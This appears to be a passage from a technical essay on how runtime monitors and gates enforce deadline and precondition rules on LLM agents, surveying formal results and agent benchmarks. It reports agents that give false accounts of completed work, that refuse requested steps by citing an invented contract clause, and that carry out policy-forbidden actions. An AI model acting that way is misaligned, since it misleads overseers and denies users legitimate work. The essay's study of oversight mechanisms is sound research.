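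If the monitor could perform the required action, it would wait until the tick at 14:10, when the obligation is still pending, and send the message itself. Whether it can do this depends on the deployment. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, sort actions by whether a monitor can add them to a run, block them, do both or only observe them. Sending an email is one of their examples of an action that a monitor can block but not add. They quote Ligatti and colleagues, who explain that the monitor may lack secret keys the action needs. For example, a monitor without the password for the company's mail server could not send the message.

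The company can change that. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) calls an event suppressable if the enforcing software can stop the system from performing it, and causable if the software can make the system perform it. Data use becomes suppressable if the system always checks with the enforcing software before processing an item. Erasure becomes causable if the system has an interface that lets the enforcing software trigger it. The 2012 analysis discussed only enforcement by suppression, as *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* notes. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, studies enforcers that can also cause events.

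A monitor that can only refuse actions leaves it to the agent to take the required ones, as an experiment with language models illustrates. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) gave agents projects in which the user asks for steps one at a time. The agent had to carry out each requested step once, unless the step was cancelled, already done or still waiting for an earlier one. In one condition, a gate refused repeated, cancelled and premature steps. One large model that did not reason before each turn got 38% of episodes fully correct when it had only the conversation to go by, and 98% with the gate. Zhang and colleagues list omissions among the errors that remain with the gate in place.

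The model in the 98% condition also received an instruction each turn, including an explicit order to execute an eligible step, so refusals alone do not account for the result. The instructions without the gate produced 84%. A simple program that attempts every requested step, with no memory of the project, scored a perfect 1.00 behind a gate that had the correct task graph. Refusals can correct an agent that attempts too much, but the same gate could not improve a program that attempts nothing, which would miss every eligible step.

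The premise about compliant runs excludes a monitor that refuses every isolation. Such a monitor is sound for the notification rule, because without an isolation there is no obligation to notify the owner, but it also stops agents that would have written to the owner in time. Ray applies the same reasoning to a rule without a deadline, that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the gate releases the payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it interferes with a run in which the confirmation would have followed.

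Because of this premise, "enforceable" can mislead readers who compare papers. Basin and colleagues include transparency in the definition. Hublet and colleagues call a policy enforceable if some enforcer keeps the system compliant, and transparently enforceable if that enforcer intervenes only where the policy would otherwise be violated. A monitor that can refuse isolations makes the notification rule enforceable in Hublet and colleagues' sense, though not transparently. The company can therefore still prevent every violation despite the impossibility result, but the monitor would also refuse isolations that would have been handled properly, and during a malware outbreak those refusals could do serious harm.

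Knowledge of the future would remove the conflict between soundness and transparency. If the monitor knew at 14:00 whether the agent would write to the owner by the deadline, it could refuse exactly those isolations that would otherwise go unannounced. Schneider defines his class to exclude mechanisms that analyse a program's code to learn about its possible runs, and he leaves open how much power this information would add. *Soteria* (2026) obtains some of this knowledge for AI agents by checking a plan before the agent starts to act. One of its test rules requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. NeMo, an existing guardrail system, could block a write that lacked an earlier read, but could not ensure that a read followed the write.

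A designer could also know something about the agent without knowing the future of any particular run. The formal definition represents this knowledge through *U*, the set of traces that could occur. If the agent were certain to notify the owner on time after every isolation, *U* would contain no missed deadlines, and a monitor that permits everything would be sound and transparent. But a company with this certainty would not need the monitor. When a language model chooses the actions, it seems safer to keep runs with missed deadlines in *U*.

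### Shutting the agent down before the deadline

One objection is that a blocking monitor could prevent the violation by stopping the run. If the monitor has its own clock, it doesn't have to wait for the agent to propose an action. It could check for pending obligations just before the deadline and shut the agent down if it finds any.

Whether this counts as compliance depends on whether the rule exempts systems that stop, as the delivery rule does. In the notation of the previous section, Basin and colleagues write the delivery rule as G(request → F≤3(deliver ∨ ¬X true)). "X true" holds whenever the trace has a next event, so "¬X true" holds only at the last event of a finite trace. The rule is therefore satisfied if, after each request, the delivery comes or the trace ends within three time units. A run that the monitor ended at 14:10 would satisfy a laptop rule with the same exemption.

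Even then the monitor would not be transparent. At the 14:10 tick, an agent that is about to notify the owner looks the same as one that has forgotten. Shutting both down cuts off a compliant run, but if the monitor waits for the next tick, the violation is already final. Ticking every second instead of every minute shortens the period in which a compliant agent can be shut down, but does not eliminate it. Judged only by the formal rule with its exemption, this defect is small, and an operator might well accept it.

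Laptop 7 is still cut off from the network, and nobody has told its owner why. The shutdown may have made matters worse, since an agent that would have sent a late message at 14:12 can no longer send any. Schneider describes a similar gap in a policy for online sales. Once a customer has paid, the policy forbids the seller to do anything except provide the service. A seller that stops operating satisfies this policy, even though the customer has paid and received nothing. A monitor can enforce this policy but not the stronger one that guarantees the service, because the stronger policy is not a safety property.

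The company can write its rule so that a shutdown doesn't count as compliance. If the monitor keeps running after the agent stops, the exemption never applies, and the tick at 14:11 makes the violation final as before. If the company instead deletes the exemption, a trace that ends right after the isolation violates the rule, although a later message could still have brought it into compliance. This stricter rule is therefore not a safety property in the ordinary sense once finite traces count as complete runs, and a blocking monitor can fail to enforce it even before the deadline. The monitor must permit the isolation because the agent may still notify the owner, but if the run ends there, the monitor has allowed a violation.

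## What refusing actions can achieve, and what it leaves undone

A monitor that can only refuse actions cannot enforce the ten-minute notification rule without also stopping agents that would have complied. A company with such a monitor can still get a weaker guarantee by counting tool calls instead of minutes, refusing any isolation the owner might not be told about, or requiring the agent to notify the owner before isolating the machine.

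### Counting tool calls instead of minutes

Suppose the notification must be one of the agent's first five tool calls after an isolation. The monitor counts the calls it has let through. After four calls without a notification, it refuses everything except the notification:

| Calls since the isolation | The agent proposes to | Response of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | read the laptop's logs | Permits it |
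| 1 | start a malware scan | Permits it |
| 2 | open a ticket | Permits it |
| 3 | search for similar alerts | Permits it |
| 4 | update the ticket | Refuses it |
| 4 | notify the owner | Permits it; the obligation is discharged |

The monitor now prevents any trace from containing a fifth call other than the notification while the obligation is pending. It is also transparent, because an agent that complies makes the notification no later than its fifth call and is never refused. The impossibility argument doesn't apply here, since the monitor can refuse the call that would complete the violation.

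Schneider points out that a monitor cannot enforce a limit on execution steps if it must always report the error and let the program try a different step, instead of stopping the program. If a refused attempt counts as a step under the laptop rule, refusing the fifth call would use up the fifth step and complete the violation. The monitor in the table avoids this by counting only calls that a tool carries out. Ferrando's monitor counts a step whenever a request arrives, so it would need a different counter.

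The notification can also fail. If the mail server returns an error on the fifth call, the agent has no calls left and the owner has not been notified. The company could leave room for a retry by setting the monitor to allow only notifications after the third call. But the monitor would then refuse any other fourth call, even when the notification would have gone through on the first attempt.

Open obligations can compete for the same call. Suppose an agent must notify the owner within five calls of isolating a laptop and within three calls of isolating a server. If it isolates a laptop and, two calls later, a server, both notifications are due by the same call. The monitor must therefore reserve the last two calls for them. A monitor that handled each obligation separately would reserve only the last call, and one owner would go without a message.

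Even with a correct count, the monitor only restricts what the agent does next. After the fourth call, the agent can return its final answer, unless another check refuses that too, or it can repeat the refused call until its budget runs out. In both cases no fifth other call runs, but the owner never gets a message. The limit also doesn't bound the delay in minutes, since one of the four calls may be a scan that runs for an hour. The company can be sure only that the agent won't make more than four other calls before it notifies the owner. This guarantee is most useful when the task needs many more calls, because the agent then can't complete the task without sending the message.

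### Refusing the isolation

A monitor can also prevent the obligation from arising. Schneider observes that excluding more runs never breaks a safety property, so a monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the original one, though it may stop runs that the original allows.

For the laptop rule, the stricter policy would permit an isolation only if the notification is certain to follow. A monitor can check some of the conditions for this, such as whether the mail server responds, whether the company has an address for the owner, and whether the agent has enough calls left in its budget. Each check removes one cause of missed notifications, but none makes the agent send the message. As long as the language model might fail to send it, the only sound choice is to refuse every isolation.

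A less drastic policy is to refuse a new isolation while the owner of a previously isolated machine is still waiting for a message. The monitor can enforce this exactly, because the rule depends only on past events and the monitor can refuse the isolation that would break it. At any time, at most one owner has lost a connection without an explanation. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) lists a similar rule for shared resources, which requires a matching release after each acquisition before the next one. A blocking monitor can refuse the next acquisition, but it cannot cause the release.

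This policy is still stricter than the ten-minute rule. An agent that isolates five infected laptops within a minute and then writes to all five owners complies with that rule, but the monitor would delay four of the isolations. The company could allow five unannounced isolations at a time instead of one, which would speed up the response to an outbreak but leave more owners uninformed if the agent stopped. It would also need a way to reset the monitor, because a mail server that stays down would otherwise block all further isolations once the agent reached the limit.

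### Turning the duty into a precondition

If the agent may notify the owner first, the company can replace the duty with a rule that the agent must not isolate a machine until it has notified the owner. A pre-action check can enforce this rule the same way it enforces the approval rule.

Barke and Murali call requirements of this kind temporal guards. Their examples include authenticating a customer before changing an account and running tests before committing code. In a worked example, an agent retrieves an order, checks the return policy and then proposes a refund. The company must have received the item before it gives a refund, so the monitor blocks the call when it finds that the customer has not yet shipped the item. The agent then asks for confirmation of the return. Barke and Murali describe the missing check as a pending obligation, but it differs from the obligation to notify a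 laptop's owner because the agent has not missed anything if it never proposes the refund.

A notification from last month would satisfy a bare precondition, so the company can require a message about this particular isolation, sent no more than ten minutes beforehand. Barke and Murali make a similar point about a calendar agent. If it checks a user's availability early in a long conversation and goes to schedule the meeting much later, the monitor should require a new check first. A blocking monitor can enforce such time limits, as it can the login rule, because the passage of time alone cannot violate them.

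Only some duties can be performed before the action that triggers them. A receipt cannot precede the payment, and reading a file back cannot verify a write that has not happened. In the laptop case, notifying the owner before isolating the laptop is possible but may defeat the purpose. If the company suspects the owner of stealing data, an early message gives the owner time to delete the evidence. If malicious software is spreading, searching for the owner's address delays the isolation.

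The message's content also changes, because beforehand the company can only announce that it intends to isolate the laptop. If the isolation then fails, or a manager withdraws the approval, the owner has false information and somebody should correct it. That correction is a new duty that follows an event, so the company again faces the problem that the precondition was meant to remove.

When the message has to follow the isolation, the company can still require the agent to prepare it beforehand. The monitor can refuse the isolation until the agent has found the owner's address and drafted the message. After the isolation, the agent only has to send the draft, which leaves fewer steps that can go wrong.

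Preconditions are common in work on agent safeguards, while deadlines in clock time are rarer. In a table of possible specifications, Barke and Murali mark rules that require certain events before an action as typical of the work they surveyed. They found no rules such as "produce a result within *n* seconds" stated in that work, and classify them as a natural extension of it.

### When a refusal causes the missed deadline

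A refusal can also make an agent miss a deadline it would otherwise have met. Suppose the company adds a data-protection policy that forbids the agent to read the employee directory or old support tickets:

| Time | Event | Response of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent proposes to isolate laptop 7 | Permits it, because a manager has approved |
| 14:02 | The agent proposes to look up the owner in the directory | Refuses it under the data-protection policy |
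| 14:05 | The agent proposes to search old tickets for the owner's address | Refuses it under the data-protection policy |
| 14:11 | Clock tick | None; the obligation is violated |

Both refusals are correct under the data-protection policy. But the agent is trying to comply with the notification rule, and it cannot send the message without the address.

Schneider notes that when several monitors run together, a run must satisfy all of their policies. If the message requires an address and the policy forbids every way of finding it, only runs without an isolation satisfy both rules, so the monitor should have refused the isolation at 14:00. A monitor that tests each proposal against each rule separately cannot detect this conflict, because the isolation itself breaks neither rule.

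Barke and Murali suggest analysing an agent's prompts, tools and policies together before deployment to find such gaps. In one of their examples, the prompt tells the agent to issue refunds, but no tool shows whether a returned item has arrived. For a rule with a deadline, the corresponding test is whether the agent can still take the required action after every trigger the monitor permits.

A monitor can cause the same harm by mistake. If its record wrongly shows that the agent has already notified the owner, the monitor may refuse the real notification as a duplicate. The gate experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how often this kind of error occurs.

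### One task record, used in four ways

Zhang and colleagues studied how strongly a record of the task should influence an agent. At the start, the agent receives the whole plan of a project, such as buying equipment for a company. Over a 44-turn conversation, the user requests steps out of order and changes the plan midway.

Each conversation contains the same traps. The user asks twice for a step whose prerequisites are incomplete, twice mentions a finished step as if it were new, and asks once about a cancelled step. The user also gives one genuine order to redo finished work. To perform a step, the agent writes a line with the step's code from the plan and the order number from the user's current message. A program compares these lines with the correct ones, so no language model judges the result.

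Zhang and colleagues sort the possible errors into six types. Only some of them involve an action that a gate can refuse:

| Error | What the agent does | What the gate can do |
|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | Repeats a finished step without an order to redo it | Refuse the action |
| Superseded | Performs a cancelled step | Refuse the action |
| Premature | Performs a step whose prerequisites are incomplete | Refuse the action, if its record of prerequisites is correct |
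| Unrequested | Performs a different step from the one requested | Nothing in the main experiment if the step is eligible |
| Omission | Fails to perform an eligible step on request | Nothing |
| Refused redo | Declines a genuine order to redo a step | Nothing |

They tested the same agent on the same projects in four conditions. In the projects with ten steps, Qwen3-235B, a large open model, had these results without reasoning before each turn:

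| Condition | What the agent receives | Projects without any error |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The plan and the conversation | 0.38 |
| Checklist | Also an accurate list of every step's status | 0.55 |
| Directives | An instruction each turn, such as to execute the step now or to decline it | 0.84 |
| Gate | The same instructions, and refusals of actions that conflict with the record | 0.98 |

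Each figure comes from 128 projects, and a project counts as a failure if it contains a single error. Accurate information often did not change the agent's behaviour. In one project, the user mentioned an insurance certificate that the agent had already obtained. The checklist marked the step as done, and the agent acknowledged this in its reply, but it repeated the step anyway.

Because the gate condition includes the directives, its score does not measure the effect of refusal alone. The closest available test without directives is a variant that puts them in the system prompt, where the models followed them less reliably. Success then fell from 0.84 to 0.39 with directives alone and from 0.98 to 0.66 with the gate. Refusals therefore still seem to help when models follow directives less reliably, but much of the 0.98 depends on the agent following them. On larger projects with Qwen3.6-35B,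 a smaller model, the same change reduced success with the gate from 0.97 to 0.26. The gate refused 70 actions in those runs. Zhang and colleagues explain that when the model does not act on a directive, the gate can only refuse, and the project then fails because a required action was not taken.

The difference between directives and the gate also depends partly on the scoring. An agent sometimes declines a step in words but includes the code and order number, and the main scoring counts this as performing the step. More lenient scoring raises the result for directives to 0.90 and leaves the gate at 0.98, and the difference is no longer statistically significant. When the model reasons before each turn, the four results are 0.80, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.95, and the last two again do not differ significantly.

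### The errors that remain behind the gate

The 128 projects behind the figure of 0.98 contained no omissions. In most other conditions, omissions made up nearly all the remaining errors. With reasoning turned on, they accounted for seven of the eight errors in ten-step projects and nine of the ten in larger ones. When Zhang and colleagues replaced purchasing with software releases, the gate left 13 errors, 11 of them omissions.

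They traced the cause of every omission in a further set of 1,280 gated projects with the same model. The plan in these runs did not state that each step should happen only once. There were 68 omissions:

- In 35 cases, the gate's record wrongly showed an eligible step as blocked.
- In 17 cases, the agent declined a step although the instruction told it to proceed.
- In 16 cases, the agent tried to perform the step but used a wrong code or order number.

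The 17 declined steps come closest to the case that the impossibility argument describes. In these steps, the record was correct and the instruction was clear, but the agent proposed no action. In nine of them, the model invented a clause about the project's termination and cited it when refusing.

In the 35 wrongly blocked steps, the gate or its instructions caused the omission. In 21 of these cases, the agent proposed the correct step and the gate refused it. A language model had built the gate's record from the user's plan and sometimes made mistakes. For example, it left a cancelled step on the list of prerequisites, so a later step waited for a step that would never happen. In other cases it failed to record an earlier step's code, so the gate could never register that step as complete. In the laptop case, a gate with this kind of error might hold back the message to the owner until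 the agent closed a ticket that no longer exists.

Simple consistency checks on the record can find these faults. Zhang and colleagues checked for missing codes, cancelled prerequisites and circular dependencies, and flagged every project with a wrongly blocked step. They then calculated from the logs that the system would have refused no correct action if it had used only directives in the flagged projects. They did not rerun the conversations, so this result applies only to individual decisions.

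The gate also has to identify which step a request concerns. When another model reworded the user's requests, the system identified the correct step about 98% of the time, down from 100%. Success with the gate fell from 1.00 to 0.78 on the same 64 projects, whereas success with the transcript alone did not change significantly. The system often confused "the major equipment acquisition" with a different purchase. It could then tell the agent that the step was already done, and the agent left the requested work undone as a result. In 11 of the 12 failed projects with an omission, the agent's answer to the first missed request named the wrong step.

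A refusal can also hide the omission from the user. With the smaller model, 70 of 86 refused actions came with a reply that read as if the work were complete, because the agent learned of the refusal only on the next turn. Reporting the refusal to the agent within the same turn removed the problem without changing the success rate. For laptop 7, a delayed report could lead the agent to tell its operator that the owner knows about the isolation when the gate has held back the message.

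### Blocking actions in airline customer service

Zhang and colleagues also tested a gate on the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customers' requests under a written company policy. With Qwen3-235B, the gate raised the success rate from 39% to 54% and cut the share of runs with a wrongful change to the records from 54% to 35%. It let through no change that broke its rules. The gate made no difference to the smaller model, which rarely attempted forbidden changes.

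Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) study the same benchmark in *Reason Less, Verify More*. They observe that many of its tools accept any request in the right format, even if the company's policy forbids it. An agent can cancel a ticket that does not qualify for cancellation, receive no error message and report success. Of the failures they observed with gpt-4o-mini, a small model, 78% ended with wrong data and no error from any tool.

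Reddy and colleagues placed four checks in front of the tools. The checks cover eligibility for cancellation, baggage allowances, changes to the number of passengers, and whether the agent has read a record before changing it. Each check compares the proposed call with the current database and either permits it or rejects it with a reason. On 50 tasks with five attempts each, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A replication with 15 new attempts per task found almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. With gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not replicate this result and call it suggestive.

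A refusal cannot make an agent do anything, but it can produce these gains because the agents were failing by taking actions that the gate could refuse. A wrongful cancellation damages the database, and later correct actions may not undo it. If the gate refuses the cancellation, the data remain correct and the agent can still complete the task.

Some tasks require little more than refusing a forbidden action. In one, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gate succeeded in all 16 attempts, while agents without it succeeded at most once in 16. In other tasks, the agent must find an acceptable alternative after the refusal, which the gate cannot ensure. In one of these, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts. Across the tasks where the gate refused at least one action, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%,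 so about two-thirds of the attempts still failed.

Under the impossibility argument, a blocking monitor cannot guarantee a required action in every run, but it can still make the action more frequent. An agent might, for example, address the message about laptop 7 to the owner of laptop 6. A gate that refuses the message and explains why may lead the agent to send it to the right person, so more owners would hear in time. The explanation may matter as much as the refusal, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the two effects. Their benchmark also scores the final state of the database, so it does not test whether an agent acts before a deadline.

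The benefit also depends on how accurate each check is. Reddy and colleagues compared the refusals with the correct solutions to the tasks. All 161 of the cancellation check's refusals were right, but 40 of the baggage check's 42 refusals wrongly blocked actions that were part of the correct solution. A third check, which turns a duty into a precondition by requiring an agent to read a record before changing it, was wrong in 20 of 90 cases. Of five candidate checks, the cancellation check was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate.

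Gates did not improve the success rate in the retail part of the benchmark, where the tools already reject many forbidden requests. The rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues attribute much of the drop to a programming error that made a gate block corrected requests the tool would have accepted.

### When the gate has to judge what is due

A gate suits the airline rules because it can usually check the database to determine whether an action is allowed. PM-Bench, another benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, tests whether an agent remembers to do something later when a certain cue appears. The cue is part of ordinary text, so the system has to judge whether it has appeared.

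Here, a visible record of the open intentions worked as well as or better than either kind of gate. Qwen3-235B scored 0.77 with the record and between 0.70 and 0.72 with the gates. The smaller model scored 0.63 with only the transcript and 0.72 with the record, but 0.55 with a gate that enforced the system's judgement of what was due. That gate refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of which the agent should have made at that moment. The study covers a single simulated week, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings.

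The laptop rule avoids most of this difficulty because its trigger is a tool call, which the monitor can recognise reliably. A company might also want the agent to reply within ten minutes whenever an owner reports that an isolation is interrupting urgent work. Owners can phrase such a report in many ways. If the gate permits replies only after recognising a report, it will refuse a required reply whenever it misses a report.

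## Monitors that can perform, delay or force the required action

The impossibility argument assumes that the monitor cannot perform the required action. A monitor that can notify the owner of laptop 7 does not depend on the agent to do it. A monitor can also delay the isolation until the agent proposes the notification. Some systems intervene earlier, while the language model is still writing its tool call.

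### Edit automata

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker model a monitor as a machine that reads the actions a program wants to take and outputs the actions that actually happen. Unlike a truncation automaton, which can only halt the program, an edit automaton has two moves:

- it can suppress the program's next action, which removes the action from the input without adding anything to the output;
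- it can insert an action of its own choice into the output, which leaves the input unchanged.

The automaton builds its other responses from insertion and suppression. It accepts an action by inserting a copy and then suppressing the original. It replaces an action by inserting a different one and then suppressing the original. It halts the program by suppressing every action from then on.

The automaton must be sound and transparent. Transparency requires a compliant sequence to come out identical, or at least equivalent, but it allows the automaton to delay actions along the way. Ligatti and colleagues use the term precise enforcement for the stricter standard, which requires the automaton to output each action of a compliant sequence as soon as the program proposes it. Edit automata get most of their additional power from being allowed to delay actions.

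### Holding back a payment

Suppose that a confirmation must follow every payment, with no deadline. The monitor starts holding actions back when the agent proposes a payment, and releases them when the agent proposes the confirmation:

| The agent proposes to | The monitor outputs | The monitor still holds |
|---|---|---|
| read the invoice | the reading of the invoice | nothing |
| pay the supplier | nothing | the payment |
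| update the ledger | nothing | the payment and the ledger update |
| confirm the payment | the payment, the ledger update and the confirmation | nothing |

The monitor must also hold back the ledger update, because otherwise it would release the update before the payment and change the order of a compliant run. In the last row, the monitor inserts the three actions one after another and then suppresses the agent's original confirmation. The complete output is identical to the complete input.

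If the agent stops after the ledger update, the output contains only the reading of the invoice. This complies with the rule because no payment has taken place. The monitor ensures that a payment takes effect only if the agent also proposes a confirmation, but it does not make the agent propose one.

Until then, the monitor has to respond to the agent as if the payment had gone through, which Ligatti and colleagues call feigning. They compare the method to intentions files in databases, which record a transaction's changes so that the database can make all of them or none.

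### Infinite renewal properties

This method works for a class of requirements that Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. A property *P* belongs to the class if every infinite run σ satisfies the following:

σ ∈ *P* ⇔ infinitely many finite prefixes of σ are in *P*

A compliant infinite run always reaches another point at which the run so far complies. At each of these points, the monitor can release every action it is holding, so it eventually outputs every action in the run. A violating infinite run has a last such point, and the monitor releases nothing after it.

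Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton can enforce every infinite renewal property, provided that the empty run complies and a program can decide which finite runs comply. Edit automata can also enforce a few properties that are not renewal properties, because when only one compliant continuation remains and the monitor can compute it, the monitor can output that continuation itself.

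The payment rule belongs to the class if any confirmation covers all earlier payments. Every prefix that ends with a confirmation then complies. A compliant run with infinitely many payments also has infinitely many confirmations, and therefore infinitely many compliant prefixes. If the payments in a compliant run stop, every prefix complies from some point on. A violating run contains a payment that no confirmation follows, so no prefix that includes this payment complies.

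Every safety property is an infinite renewal property, but only some liveness properties are:

| Liveness property | Infinite renewal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A run that does anything eventually performs an audit | Yes | Every prefix that includes the audit complies |
| The run never ends | No | Infinite runs comply, but none of their finite prefixes do |
| The run ends | No | Infinite runs violate the property, but all their finite prefixes comply |
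| Every resource that the program opens is eventually closed | No, if there are several resources | Some resource may be open at every point of a compliant run |

The last row also applies to payments if each one needs its own confirmation. A run might begin with payment 1, payment 2, confirmation 1, payment 3, confirmation 2, payment 4 and confirmation 3, and continue in this pattern forever. The agent confirms every payment, but at least one is always awaiting confirmation, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can release everything and would hold back the entire run.

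A company that does not care about the order of unrelated payments can avoid this problem by having the monitor release each payment together with its own confirmation. The output then differs from the input, but it still satisfies the definition of transparency if the company treats the two sequences as equivalent.

The definition restricts only infinite runs, so if every run ends, every property is an infinite renewal property. Agents' runs usually do end because their budgets are limited, but a monitor still may not be able to enforce every rule on them in practice. For some rules, it would have to hold back every action until the agent had finished, and few agents can work without seeing the effects of their actions.

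### What a deadline changes in Ray's result

Ray proves that a gate in front of irreversible actions can enforce strictly fewer policies than an edit automaton. Ray's example is the payment rule without a deadline. The gate must allow or block the payment immediately, so it cannot wait for the confirmation.

The gate in this proof can allow an action, block it or substitute another. Substitution does not help, because replacing the payment with something different alters a run in which the agent would have confirmed, and substituting an equivalent payment leaves the original problem in place. If the gate turns one of the agent's later actions into a confirmation, it may interfere with an agent that was about to confirm anyway. Without a deadline, the gate can never determine that it has to intervene.

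How a deadline changes the result depends on its unit. If the confirmation must be among the next five actions after the payment, Ray's main theorem applies and a gate can enforce the rule by counting, though the agent may still never confirm. A gate can also enforce by counting a rule that the notification must be among the agent's next five tool calls.

If the limit is ten minutes, the gate cannot enforce the rule, for the same reason that it cannot enforce the notification rule.

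A time limit makes the problem easier for a monitor that can perform the confirmation itself, because the monitor can wait until just before the limit and then act if the agent hasn't. If the confirmation only has to happen "eventually", any moment the monitor picks might be too early, because the agent could still have confirmed on its own.

### Performing the action just before the deadline

Hublet and colleagues present such a monitor, WhyEnf, in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024). WhyEnf can respond to the system's actions. It can also send the system a command before any clock tick, even when the system is doing nothing, which they call proactive enforcement.

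One of their rules comes from data-protection law and requires a company to delete a user's data within 30 days of a request. The monitor cannot prevent the request, but it can make the system delete the data. In their worked example, the request arrives on day 10 and the system takes no action:

| Day | Time left for the deletion | What WhyEnf does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 days | Records an obligation to delete the data |
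| 11 | 29 days | Updates the obligation |
| 39 | 1 day | Updates the obligation |
| 40 | None | Orders the deletion before the clock moves to day 41 |

At each step, the algorithm splits the rule into a part that must hold now and a part that it can pass on to the next step. While time is left, it can pass on the whole requirement to delete the data. When no time is left, it must order the deletion to satisfy the rule. If the system had deleted the data on day 20, it would have met the obligation, and WhyEnf would not have intervened. For laptop 7, WhyEnf would record the obligation at 14:00 and send the message after 14:10, before the tick to 14:11.

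The algorithm requires a finite time limit for any action it may have to perform, because it could otherwise postpone the action forever. Hublet and colleagues note that a monitor could enforce "eventually" by acting after some arbitrary delay. But the user could instead write that delay into the rule as the time limit.

They also prove that only safety properties have a transparent enforcer in their model. This is compatible with the result about edit automata because an edit automaton can hold an action back and release it later, whereas WhyEnf has to let it through or suppress it immediately.

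WhyEnf's guarantee depends on timing. The monitor must receive events in the order in which they happen, and the interval *t* between clock ticks must satisfy

*t* > δ_S + 2δ_C + δ_E

Here δ_S is the longest time the system needs to report its events and carry out the monitor's commands, δ_C is the longest time for communication in one direction, and δ_E is the longest time the monitor needs to decide. If these are 20 seconds, 1 second and 1 second for the company's mail system, the ticks must be more than 23 seconds apart. One tick per minute is acceptable, but one per second is not.

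Hublet and colleagues tested WhyEnf on data-protection rules, using a log from a real system with 5,630 events over 515 days. They report that it enforced all the rules that a monitor could check, in real time and with modest overhead. In *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, Hublet, Lima and colleagues present EnfGuard, a successor that is up to 30 times faster than earlier tools. Across six benchmarks, its maximum rate ranged from 1,000 to 10,000 events per second. An agent that makes a tool call every few seconds produces far fewer events, so message delivery time is likely to matter more than the monitor's computation time.

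### Delaying the trigger

Srinivas Pinisetty, Yliès Falcone and colleagues have studied monitors that delay events. Such a monitor stores an event and releases it when doing so satisfies the rule. The monitor does not need to be able to perform the required action itself, but the method works only if the event can wait and will have the same effect later.

A delay can help with the notification rule only if it affects the isolation. Suppose the agent proposes to isolate laptop 7 at 14:00 but does not propose the message until 14:12:

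| Monitor | Isolation | Notification | Ten-minute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits both actions immediately | 14:00 | 14:12 | Violated |
| Holds the isolation until the agent proposes the message | 14:12 | 14:12 | Satisfied |

The monitor has moved the start of the ten minutes. Delaying the message could not have rescued the first run, because the message was already late. In the second run, laptop 7 stays connected for another twelve minutes, and any malicious software on it can keep spreading. If the agent never proposes the message, the monitor never isolates the laptop.

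The second monitor also delays the isolation when the agent would have complied on its own by sending the message at 14:05. It therefore counts as transparent only if the company regards an isolation at 14:05 as equivalent to one at 14:00. Ligatti and colleagues mention this limit of their model, since a time-dependent action may behave differently if the monitor releases it later.

Some monitors use prediction to avoid part of the wait. Ray cites 2017 work by Pinisetty and colleagues in which the monitor acts before the trace is complete and does not store events. This helps if the monitor has enough information about what the system can do next. It has little such information about a language model that might omit the message.

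### Constraining the model while it writes a tool call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which checks a tool call while the language model is generating it. A model writes text in units called tokens, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. If a call would break a rule, Agent-C can therefore discard its tokens and have the model generate a different call.

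With an open model, the process has four steps:

1. The model generates the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace.
3. A solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true together, tests whether the new trace still has a compliant continuation.
4. If it does, the tool runs. If not, Agent-C goes back to the start of the call and the model tries again.

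Companies that offer closed models usually do not reveal the probabilities of all tokens, so Agent-C has to request a complete new response from these models. If the model does not produce a compliant call within a fixed number of attempts, Agent-C inserts a harmless call that records an error, so that the model can take the failure into account in its next turn.

Agent-C's rule language has a predicate called After, which expresses a required action. For example, a rule can require the agent to close a file after opening it. While the agent is working, this rule alone does not exclude any call, because the agent can still close the file later.

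The rule takes effect when the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call. Agent-C then checks whether the trace may end there. If the file is still open, Agent-C ends the run with an error status indicating that calls may still be pending. It does not make the model close the file. The theorem that guarantees compliance covers only runs that end with the safe status.

Agent-C can block tool calls but cannot force the model to make one. Constrained generation could in principle force a call to the notification tool by allowing only tokens that form that call. But the software would also have to stop the model from giving a final answer first, and prompt it before the deadline even if the agent was waiting for a long scan to finish. Agent-C's language also has no operator for the next step, so it cannot express "within five calls", although Kamath and colleagues say such an operator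 could be added.

They tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks in customer service. In the table, a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy:

| Model and tasks | Compliant runs, without and with Agent-C | Completed tasks, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
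| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the user tries to obtain something the policy forbids. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of the retail attempts. With Agent-C, no model did so in any attempt. However, the checks increased Qwen3-32B's average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

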